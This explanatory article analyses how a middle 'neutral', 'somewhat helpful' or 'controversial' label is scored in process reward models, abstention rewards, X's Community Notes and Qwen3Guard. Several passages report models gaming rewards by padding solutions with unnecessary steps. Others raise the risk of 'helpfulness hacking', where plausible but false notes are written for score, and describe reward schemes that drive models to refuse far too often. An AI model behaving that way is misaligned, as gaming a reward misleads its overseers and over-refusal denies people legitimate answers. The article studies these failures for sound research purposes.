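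The differences are too small to rank the four rules. The best rule got 391 of 500 problems right and the worst got 387. Even if those two rules had disagreed on only four problems, a sign test would give p = 0.125, and any further disagreements would raise it. Counting neutral as positive also had no consistent effect, giving four more correct answers with the product and one fewer with the minimum.

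### Why the choice hardly mattered, and where it would

Several features of the test reduced the effect of how neutral steps were scored. OpenAI checked only the final answer, and a neutral step, which is correct by the raters' instructions, is weak evidence of whether that answer is right. The reward model also compared solutions to the same problem. If most of them begin by restating the question, counting that step as negative lowers nearly all the scores together and changes their order little. With 1,860 candidates, another correct solution can often replace one that falls in the ranking.

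Moderation has none of these protections. A platform judges a single version of each comment against a cut-off, rather than choosing the best of 1,860, so whether neutral counts as good or bad decides what happens to every comment near the boundary. If 80% of comments are good, 15% neutral and 5% bad, a strict platform that removes both neutral and bad comments removes four times as many as a lenient one that removes only the bad. Moderation also has no correct final answer that a platform could use to check which choice worked better.

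OpenAI also used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. When developers instead train a model to raise its score, it can earn reward by adding neutral steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites reports that models trained this way often add many correct but unnecessary steps, or write extremely few, without getting more answers right. PRM800K's instructions would class almost all such unnecessary steps as neutral.

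How much a model gains from padding a solution depends on how the step scores are combined. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed models splitting simple operations into many tiny steps when part of the reward was the average step score. A solution with three correct steps out of four has an average of 75%. Adding twelve trivial correct steps raises it to 15 out of 16, or 94%, without fixing the mistake. A product or a minimum can't rise when a step is added. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up step scores led a model to write more "thinking" steps instead of attempting the solution, and it recommends using the minimum. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports an experiment in which the reward climbed quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell. So the close results in OpenAI's table don't show what happens once a model trains on the score.

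Three-valued step labels have nevertheless become common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives their typical values as 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect.

### Giving the middle label a value of one half

OpenAI put off the decision about neutral until after training. Liu and colleagues, whose simulation compared two, three and five levels, build the decision into the training itself. Their raters compare two answers, and the labels "better", "same" and "worse" become Z = 1, 0.5 and 0. If the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, the loss is

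−Z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. With only the labels 1 and 0, this is the usual loss for training on comparisons. With Z = 0.5, it is the average of the losses for "better" and "worse".

If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher, the loss for "same" is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 1.31 = 0.81, because σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. The table compares this loss with the losses at other score gaps.

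| Rater's label for the first answer | Z | Loss at r₁ − r₂ = 0 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| same | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| worse | 0 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |

For "same", the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tied pair moves its scores closer together. A team that drops tied pairs loses this information.

The value 0.5 relies on that simulation's assumption that the label, averaged over raters, equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose 80% of people would choose the first answer if they had to pick one, but 50% of raters say "better", 40% "same" and 10% "worse", because many of them see little difference. The average label is then 0.7 instead of 0.8, so the reward model learns a gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 instead of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and understates people's preference for the first answer.

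Liu and colleagues suggest stating the numbers in the instructions. For a five-level scale, raters would read that "slightly better" means 75% of people prefer the first answer. This gives the label a clear value, but raters have to guess other people's opinions as well as judge the answers. Like any average, the percentage also doesn't distinguish indifference from an even split.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, three labels are at least as good as two by a measure called Rademacher complexity, which describes how easily a type of model can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. The benefit disappears with unlimited data, because both sets of labels then lead to the same average loss.

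The measured gain varies with the training method. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Llama model with a hinge loss, the third level raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by only 0.4 percentage points (from 75.8% to 76.2%), compared with 3.5 before. The smaller gain is well within the variation between training runs.

They also trained models on 32,768 pairs while varying the share of ties. On data like the training data, the Gemma model's accuracy rose from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were ties. On unfamiliar data, accuracy varied with no clear pattern. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell to about 50% or below, because a reward model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same score. A moderation team that trains on neutral labels this way therefore needs plenty of good and bad labels too.

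### Learning the distances from the labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object to choosing such numbers by hand. They adapt ordinal regression, so that the reward model learns the boundaries between labels along with the scores. For better, same and worse, the simplest version has one boundary, ζ, on each side of zero. If s is the gap between the two scores, the probability of "same" is

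σ(ζ − s) − σ(−ζ − s)

When scores are equal, raters say "same" 46% of the time if ζ = 1 and 24% of the time if ζ = 0.5. A team doesn't have to guess ζ, because training fits it to how often its raters say "same."

The evidence comes from real human labels, though on seven levels instead of three. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and scored the resulting reward models on two benchmarks, for a total of twelve comparisons. Their main method had a higher overall score than hand-picked probabilities in eleven. It came first in seven when compared with all the alternatives, including two other ways of weighting strong preferences. These results are good, but they don't settle which method a team should use.

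The researchers also shifted labels by one level, as a stricter or more lenient rater might. Whether they shifted some or all of the labels, the average score on one benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels, because the learned boundaries offset most of the shift. Replacing labels at random did more harm than shifting them once the random labels made up a large part of the data.

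The 2020 hate speech scale built from ten ordinal questions already estimates such boundaries for single comments. A platform using a scale like this still has to decide how severe a comment must be for the platform to remove it.

### When the middle value is a reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer factual questions using a three-valued reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. The 0 doesn't come from a rater's opinion, but the comparison still shows how the number given to the middle value affects the model. The table shows averages over four sets of questions for a Llama model that answered without looking anything up.

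| Reward for correct, "I don't know", wrong | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1 | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |

Raising the middle value from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by two thirds but also lowered correct answers by about six percentage points. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, scoring the neutral label differently changed the result by less than one point.

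This happens because the training method samples a group of responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In a group of two wrong answers and two "I don't know" responses, the two-valued reward is −1 for all four, so the model learns nothing. With the three-valued reward, the average is −0.5, and training makes "I don't know" more likely and the wrong answers less likely. "I don't know" scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group.

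With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher average reward than declining only if the model is right more than half the time. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes this cut-off adjustable by setting the reward for a wrong answer to −λ. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is p − λ(1 − p) for answering and 0 for declining, so it should answer when p is above λ/(1 + λ). The cut-off is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 99% for λ = 100.

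Raising the middle value has the same effect. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 also put the cut-off at 75%, because the step from wrong to "I don't know" is again three times the step from "I don't know" to correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for declining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

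The same arithmetic applies to an AI moderator that can refer a comment to a human reviewer. If a correct decision earns 1, a referral 0 and a wrong decision −3, the moderator scores best by referring every comment it has less than a 75% chance of judging correctly. A platform can set that threshold from the harm a mistake does and the cost of a reviewer's time, which is a firmer basis than placing the middle value halfway by habit.

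*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer can still make a model refuse far too often. On hard questions, most of the groups of responses that affect this behaviour contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusals keep getting the higher reward. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning on that question stops, even if the model could later have learned to answer it. The equivalent for an AI moderator would be to send every difficult comment to human reviewers and never get better at judging such comments.

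## Community Notes: helpful, somewhat helpful, not helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also counts its middle label as one half. Its scoring model takes account of who gave each rating rather than simply averaging the numbers, and gives the highest scores to notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers known as contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note under the post if its score is high enough. These labels are close to good, neutral and bad, though they rate the note rather than the post. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), contributors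 need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they must rate other people's notes before they can write their own.

### The middle option

Raters had only two options until June 2021. Twitter introduced the three-level scale in July, according to *Unpacking polarization* (2023), a study of agreement and hostility in online ratings. It may have added the middle option for notes with both strengths and weaknesses. Contributors can tick reasons for their rating, and Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that those who choose "somewhat helpful" can tick both good points and bad ones. They can use this rating for a note with solid sources and a sneering tone, whereas with two options they had to ignore either the sources or the tone.

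"Somewhat helpful" means that a note is of middling quality, and a value of one half makes more sense for this meaning of a middle label than for any other. Contributors who can't judge a note can leave it unrated, so they have less reason than paid annotators to choose the middle label.

Most pairs of raters and notes have no rating. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the Twitter team behind the system, reports that contributors wrote 15,368 notes in the first 45 weeks and 7,544 raters gave 160,677 ratings, which covers about 0.14% of the possible pairs. Of the ratings, 58% were "helpful", 35% "not helpful" and 7% "somewhat helpful", although the middle option existed for only about half of that period.

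### How the scoring model works

The model that Wojcik and colleagues describe predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which captures how readily contributors in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is high for a lenient rater and low for a strict one.
- i_n is the note intercept, and X uses it as the note's score.
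- f_u × f_n is the rater's factor multiplied by the note's factor. It is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't.

The model fits its intercepts and factors to the ratings, coded 1, 0.5 and 0, by minimizing squared prediction errors. It isn't given raters' politics, but in practice the rater factor lines up closely with left and right. The calculation leaves out pairs without a rating, so a missing rating doesn't count as "somewhat helpful".

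Fitting also applies a penalty, called regularisation, that pulls every number towards zero. In the 2022 version, the penalty was five times higher for intercepts than for factors (0.15 against 0.03). The model therefore uses the viewpoint factors to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it raises a note's intercept, which represents helpfulness to everyone.

X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, a threshold in place since 2022. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this threshold in *Auditing the Auditors*, along with a second one of −0.05, below which a note counts as not helpful. They add that X's production system has changed over time and may include other adjustments, such as separate calculations for some topics. Notes between the two thresholds get the status "needs more ratings". This status fits a new note with six ratings, but a note can also get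 it after hundreds of people have rated it, if they split along political lines.

A small example, without the mean, the rater intercepts or the penalty, shows how the model separates broad support from one-sided support. Twelve raters lean one way (factor +1) and four lean the other way (factor −1).

| Note | Ratings from the twelve | Ratings from the four | Average | Note intercept | Note factor |
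|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | all 1 | all 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | half 1, half 0.5 | half 1, half 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R | all 0.5 | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note P, fitting the ratings requires i_n + f_n = 1 for the twelve raters and i_n − f_n = 0 for the four, so i_n and f_n are both 0.5. For note Q, each side's ratings average 0.75, so i_n + f_n and i_n − f_n both equal 0.75, which makes the intercept i_n 0.75 and the factor f_n zero. In this simplified model, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, however many raters each side has. If twelve more supporters with a factor of +1 rated P as helpful, its average rating would rise to 0.86, but its intercept would stay at 0.5.

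Notes P and R have the same intercept, although P divides the raters and R is rated somewhat helpful by all of them. The model records this difference in the note factor, but the threshold applies only to the intercept. The value of 0.5 for the middle label also matters. At 0.25, note Q would drop to 0.63 and R to 0.25, while P would stay the same because nobody rated it somewhat helpful.

None of these intercepts can be compared with the 0.40 threshold, because the full model first subtracts the mean and the rater's leniency. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write the calculation in a convenient form. An adjusted rating is what remains after subtracting the mean, the rater intercept and the viewpoint term. With the other terms held fixed, the score of a note with n ratings is

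i_n = (sum of adjusted ratings)/(n + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. In note P, all sixteen adjusted ratings are 0.5, since the supporters' ratings lose 0.5 and the opponents' gain 0.5. The λ in the denominator lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

Twitter tested the model in surveys that showed some people a tweet with a note and others the tweet alone. In December 2021, notes chosen by this kind of model made people 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. Notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%. The 41% figure is probably an overestimate, because Twitter used the same survey to choose among several candidates. In a new survey in April 2022 the reduction was 26%, though that sample included some notes that scored below the threshold for publication.

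### Training a model on predicted ratings

Notes often arrive too late. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which the average note took 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. A language model can research and write a note much faster than a volunteer.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting AI systems write notes while people keep the sole right to rate them. Three of the paper's authors worked on Community Notes at X. They also proposed training the AI writers on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work in four steps:

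1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different types of contributors would rate a new note.
2. Have a language model write a note, and predict its ratings.
3. Calculate from those predictions the intercept the note would probably receive.
4. Use that intercept as the reward, so that the language model learns to write notes with higher scores.

A model rewarded with the intercept gains more from writing Q than from writing P. If the reward were an ordinary average, the model would gain equally from both, and on a platform where one side has more raters, it could do well by pleasing that side alone.

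But this makes the reward depend heavily on predictions for the smaller side. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that the four opponents of note P will call it somewhat helpful. Note P's predicted average rises from 0.75 to 0.88, while its predicted intercept rises from 0.5 to 0.75, matching note Q's. The model also has fewer ratings from the smaller side to learn from, so its predictions for that side are more likely to be wrong.

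The most serious risk Li, De and colleagues raise is what they call "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. This is a form of over-optimisation, and better research skills could make it worse, because a capable model can assemble plausible evidence for almost any claim. They suggest giving raters AI tools that present the case for and against a note's claims, so that people don't judge the note on polish alone.

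A second danger is that the notes converge on one bland, inoffensive style. The value of the middle label adds to this danger, because a cautious note that everybody rates somewhat helpful earns 0.5 in the simplified model, as much as a sharp note that one side rates helpful and the other rates not helpful. The cautious note also carries less risk of a bad score. Li, De and colleagues propose an extra reward for notes that try new approaches, though a model could also learn to write notes that are different without being useful.

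The other two risks are that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate, and that human writers may lose interest when machines do most of the writing. Fewer writers could mean fewer raters, which would leave the reward model with less human judgement to learn from. The paper is a proposal and doesn't report a model trained this way.

### AI writers on X

X put the first half of the proposal into practice. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that X promised "Humans still in charge" when it announced AI note writers. The AI writers began publishing in September 2025. Early on, according to Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown to the public each day. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the period to March 2026, counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, 24 of them active.

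Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of the notes by May 2026. It criticised how much influence this gave a few hobbyists and researchers, whose technical choices affect which topics and languages get notes. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that people clearly value the AI notes. Indicator also reported that X has announced that human writers will refine notes drafted by bots. Li, De and colleagues had also suggested this division of work.

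The most detailed evidence on quality comes from Li and Bakker, who also worked on the 2025 proposal. They built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post it received that users had flagged, the language model Grok-4-fast searched the web and X, then GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The system declined to write a note for 36% of posts, mostly because readers were unlikely to find those posts misleading. Neither model had been trained on Community Notes ratings for the experiment, so the results show how well prompted models perform but don't test the proposed reward.

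The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score, same raters for every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

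Timing distorts the comparison in the first two rows, which seem to favour human writers. X let the AI writer see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes had longer to collect ratings, and the scoring model's penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. With λ = 2, chosen here for illustration, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.42 would score 0.385 after 22 ratings and 0.404 after 51, and X would show it only in the second case.

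To deal with this, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, and recalculated the scores. AI notes then scored slightly but significantly higher. They also reached "helpful" status more often (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference was not significant. So few notes of either kind passed the threshold because only about eight ratings per note remained.

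Li and Bakker also modelled the individual ratings. Among politically central raters, human notes averaged about 0.79 on the scale from 0 to 1, and AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. Because the middle label counts as 0.5, that difference could mean that ten raters in a hundred switched from "not helpful" to "helpful", or that twenty moved up one level. In a version of the model that sorts raters into three groups, the AI advantage was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 among left-leaning raters and only 0.012 among right-leaning raters, although Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as doing better across the political spectrum.

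Direct comparisons by the same person also point to a small advantage for AI notes. When contributors rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same label 71% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note higher in 13.2%. X marks AI notes as such, so some of these ratings may reflect what people think of AI.

The reasons raters ticked show where the difference came from. Among ratings that were at least "somewhat helpful", they credited AI notes with good sources more often (58% against 51%). Among ratings below "helpful", they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). But they said more often that the AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26%), usually because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

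### Which raters should count more

After adjusting for viewpoint and leniency, the model gives every remaining rater equal influence on a note's score. X tries to exclude poor raters. The 2022 version fitted the model once, gave each note a provisional status, and dropped raters whose early ratings matched that status less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar check on people's own notes together removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. In September 2022, X added Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes.

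Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that, under this rule, people learn to guess the outcome. They re-ran X's public code on ratings from before and after October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the main political divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained had moved closer to the centre. In a fixed group of 1,202 contributors, the correlation between ratings and how closely the rater's viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Notes on controversial topics also became less common relative to notes on other topics.

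These changes fit the explanation, but Rating Impact wasn't the only thing that changed. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon afterwards made Community Notes the centre of its fact-checking. Changes in the posts, the notes or the contributors' mood could each have weakened the link between viewpoint and rating. Following the same 1,202 people rules out a change in who was rating, but it doesn't separate the effect of Rating Impact from the effects of the change in ownership.

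Two papers from 2026 propose replacing equal influence with weights, and they define a reliable rater differently. Goyal, Arora and Goel multiply the note intercept by a number for each rater, called quality sensitivity:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

A rater whose adjusted ratings follow the quality of notes gets a high ρ_u and more influence, while someone who votes purely by political side gets a ρ_u near zero and almost no influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, this model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than X's to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note gets once many ratings are in, since nobody knows the note's true quality. Raters' sensitivity was similar across two halves of the data, so it seems to be a stable trait.

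Alimohammadi and colleagues instead measure how stable a rater's errors are. They fit the usual model, calculate how far each rating is from the model's prediction, and give more weight to raters whose errors vary little. A rater who disagrees with the majority in a predictable way therefore keeps their influence. Their method predicted unseen ratings better than X's own.

Goyal, Arora and Goel consider this kind of weighting and reject it, because predictable partisans can look reliable. Take a partisan who ignores quality and always gives exactly the rating that viewpoint and leniency predict. The model's prediction also includes the note's intercept, so the partisan's error on each note equals the missing intercept. If intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of those errors is 0.04. If a careful rater responds to quality but makes random errors with a standard deviation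 of 0.3, the variance of those errors is 0.09. Weighting by one over the variance would therefore give the partisan more than twice the careful rater's influence, while weighting by sensitivity to quality would give the partisan none.

But the model learns the quality of notes from everybody's ratings, so a high quality sensitivity (ρ_u) still means that a rater agrees with the group after the model adjusts for politics. If X tied privileges to ρ_u, contributors would again have a reason to guess how others will rate. It would be safer to weight ratings by ρ_u without telling raters their score or rewarding them for it, but this is hard because X publishes its code and data.

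People have tried to manipulate note ratings. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel with over 160,000 subscribers had asked them to rate a note "not helpful". The note had reached "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it roughly a day later. This doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since notes also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in. The report found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations in which a small fraction of poor raters kept helpful notes from appearing.

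Goyal, Arora and Goel warn that new accounts are especially dangerous. The penalty keeps a new rater's factor near zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it, so a partisan newcomer looks neutral. Twelve extra supporters with a factor of +1 did not raise note P's intercept. If twelve new accounts with a factor of 0 rate it helpful instead, the best fit has an intercept of 0.75, the same as the broadly supported note Q. Requirements for account age and past ratings make this attack slower and harder. When Goyal and colleagues added coordinated attackers to real data, quality sensitivity greatly reduced the effect on the targeted notes. A patient attacker could still build up influence by rating ordinary notes sensibly for months. Alimohammadi and colleagues see a more basic problem, which is that a reward for agreement can make honest contributors behave strategically too.

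### Is a note that both sides like true?

The standard objection to Community Notes is that approval from both sides is different from accuracy. Raters on both sides may like a false note, and one side may reject a true one. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged the first problem from the start, noting that large groups may rate a misleading note helpful if it fits what they already believe.

There is more evidence of the second problem. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never reached users. They also cite research showing that accurate notes are less likely to reach "helpful" status on more polarising subjects. For example, if Note P were true and its four opponents rejected it for political reasons, its low intercept would be an error that no number of additional supporters from the same side would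 correct.

Defenders reply that a correction works only if people trust it, and that many people don't trust professional fact-checkers. In the April 2022 survey, the notes' effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Meta also says, on its *Community Notes* page about the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, that it shouldn't be an arbiter of truth. On accuracy, Mohammadi and colleagues report, based on *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022), that contributors' judgements often matched those of expert fact-checkers.

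That reply has gaps. The comparison with experts used data up to September 2021, before Twitter chose the present scoring model, so it is weak evidence of which notes the model selects. Twitter's surveys measured whether people stopped agreeing with a tweet, and a persuasive false note could have the same effect. The newer data on AI notes don't settle the matter either. Among the people who rated notes below "helpful", 24% ticked "incorrect" for AI notes and 23% for human ones, which is not a significant difference. The AI writer's advantage was in tone and sources.

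The defence is strongest for notes by volunteers, most of whom presumably believe what they write. But a model trained on the score would keep any phrasing that raised its predicted ratings, true or false. X could have experts check a random sample of high-scoring notes before using the score as a reward, and repeat the check during training. If scores kept rising while the share of accurate notes fell, the training should stop.

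## Qwen3Guard: safe, controversial, unsafe

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", comes from conflicts between two classifiers, whereas Community Notes gets its middle label from people. Qwen added the label so that companies with different rules could use the same guard model. A company can count controversial items as unsafe (Qwen's "strict mode") or as safe ("loose mode").

Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on about 1.19 million prompts and responses and published it in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the three-level label, the model outputs a harm category, such as violence or copyright violation, and indicates whether a response is a refusal.

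### Why "unsafe" varies between datasets

Most public datasets for guard models have only two labels, and their makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Qwen found that WildGuard, an earlier guard model, matched the labels in NVIDIA's Aegis dataset well but flagged too many prompts in a dataset from OpenAI. The mismatch was larger for prompts than for responses, and Qwen suspects this is because dataset makers disagree about whether borderline prompts should pass. A question about how pickpockets choose their victims might be labeled safe in one dataset and unsafe in another, so a classifier trained on both would learn from similar prompts with opposite labels.

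Labels can also be inconsistent within a single dataset. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) points out that annotators often weigh several criteria at once but record one verdict. The paper separates three of these criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions for doing harm. An obscene joke between friends might fail only the first. When a text called for different labels on intent and instructions, the four language models tested often gave the same answer for both. Adding a "controversial" label doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show which criterion is in dispute.

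NVIDIA had already tried a middle label in 2024. Raters for Aegis could mark ambiguous items "needs caution", and NVIDIA trained two guard models on the results. The defensive model treats "needs caution" as unsafe and the permissive model treats it as safe. A company has to choose between them before it labels anything. Qwen3Guard keeps the middle label in its output, so a company can later change how it treats those items without running the model again.

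### How Qwen made the controversial label

Qwen had few controversial examples to train on, whether from human annotators or from synthetic data. Language models had produced many of its safe and unsafe labels. Several versions of Qwen's own models labelled the data and voted, and Qwen used a small set of human labels as a reference. It then created the third label in four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
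2. Train two classifiers on half A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flags more items than the other.
3. Have both classifiers label half B. Keep the label where they agree, and mark the item controversial where they conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Splitting the data matters because a classifier might simply repeat a label that it had memorised in training.

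Changing the proportions moves the line between safe and unsafe, and a short calculation shows how far. Suppose that a well-calibrated classifier trained on the original data gives an item a probability p of being unsafe, so the odds are p/(1 − p). If an engineer makes unsafe examples k times as common relative to safe ones, the odds become

k × p/(1 − p)

The classifier flags the item when the odds exceed 1, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + k). For example, with invented values of k, a classifier with k = 3 flags everything above 25%, while one with k = 1/3 flags only items above 75%. The two classifiers give different labels to items between 25% and 75%, and those items become controversial. Qwen tuned its proportions on a validation set.

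By this calculation, extra unsafe examples make a classifier stricter. Consistent with this, doubling the share of safe examples in Qwen's early experiments made the model more permissive. But Qwen describes the strict classifier, which tends to predict "unsafe", as the one trained with extra *safe* examples, and the loose one as trained with extra unsafe examples. The description most likely swaps the two classifiers. This doesn't change which items become controversial, because an item is controversial when the two classifiers disagree, whatever they are called. Anyone who repeats the method should still check which classifier flags more.

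Qwen then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct errors in all three labels. This raised the 4B model's average scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

An item could be labelled "controversial" without any people disagreeing about it. Human raters disagree over moderation for reasons such as missing context and differing values, whereas these two classifiers disagree over items near a boundary they learned from the same labels. If those labels contain a shared error, such as a bias against a dialect, both classifiers can repeat it with high confidence. They can also disagree over a clumsy translation that any reader would recognise as harmless. Qwen defines "controversial" in terms of context and dispute, but the procedure measured how close an item was to the classifiers' boundary. Items near the boundary may often be ones people dispute, but comparing Qwen3Guard with two-way benchmark labels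 can't show how often. Measuring this would require labels from many people on a sample of controversial items.

The label also affects the training of a second version of the guard, which checks a response while a chatbot is still writing it. To find where a bad response turns harmful, Qwen had several language models continue it from successive points and labelled the completed texts with Qwen3Guard. A point counted as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe. Because controversial continuations count as unsafe here, the training data partly follows the strict reading, whichever mode a company later chooses.

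### What the third label added

Qwen scored its models with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that the benchmark also calls unsafe, and recall is the share of the benchmark's unsafe items that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals

F1 = 2C/(U + F)

where C is the number of items correctly flagged, U the number that the benchmark calls unsafe and F the number flagged. Papers on guard models usually multiply it by 100. For example, if a benchmark has 20 unsafe prompts and a guard flags 25 prompts, 15 of them correctly, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 30/45, or 67.

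Suppose the guard called ten more prompts controversial. Flagging them too raises F1 to 69 if four of them are unsafe, and lowers it to 65 if three are. Flagging controversial items raises F1 whenever the unsafe share among them is more than half the current F1, and here that threshold is only one third. F1 can therefore be higher under the strict reading even when most of the extra flags are mistakes, which a platform worried about wrongful removals might not accept.

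Qwen tested the third label by comparing two versions of the 4B model, one trained with the controversial label and one without. The table shows their F1 scores on seven sets of prompts, before Qwen3-32B corrected the labels.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
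| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Counting controversial as safe raised F1 by about ten points on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, and on OpenAI's set. Counting it as unsafe raised F1 by almost five points on Aegis. These large gains support Qwen's view that the benchmarks follow different rules. By the half-of-F1 rule, fewer than 41% of the controversial prompts in ToxicChat were labeled unsafe in that dataset, and more than 37% of those in Aegis were.

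But in the bottom row, the model with two labels has a slightly higher average. The third label raised that average, to 89.4, only when Qwen picked the better reading for each benchmark after seeing the scores. On seven sets of responses, where the datasets' rules differ less, the average was 82.2 with two labels, 83.1 with the strict reading and 83.4 with the better reading for each set.

Qwen states in its tables that its headline results use the same selection. The 8B model averages 90.0 on English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor. With one fixed reading for all seven benchmarks, Qwen3Guard would average 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the reading, which is slightly below PolyGuard.

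Choosing a reading of "controversial" after seeing the results can be fair. A company could label a few hundred of its own prompts and keep the reading that fits its rules. With only two readings, a reasonably large sample leaves little room for a lucky choice. The comparison is unfair because no similar choice was made for the two-label model. A two-label classifier also produces a probability, and an engineer can move its cut-off from 50% to 30% for a strict site or 70% for a permissive one. If "controversial" is roughly a band of probabilities around the boundary, moving the cut-off might have much the same effect as switching readings.

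### Strict and loose readings in later tests

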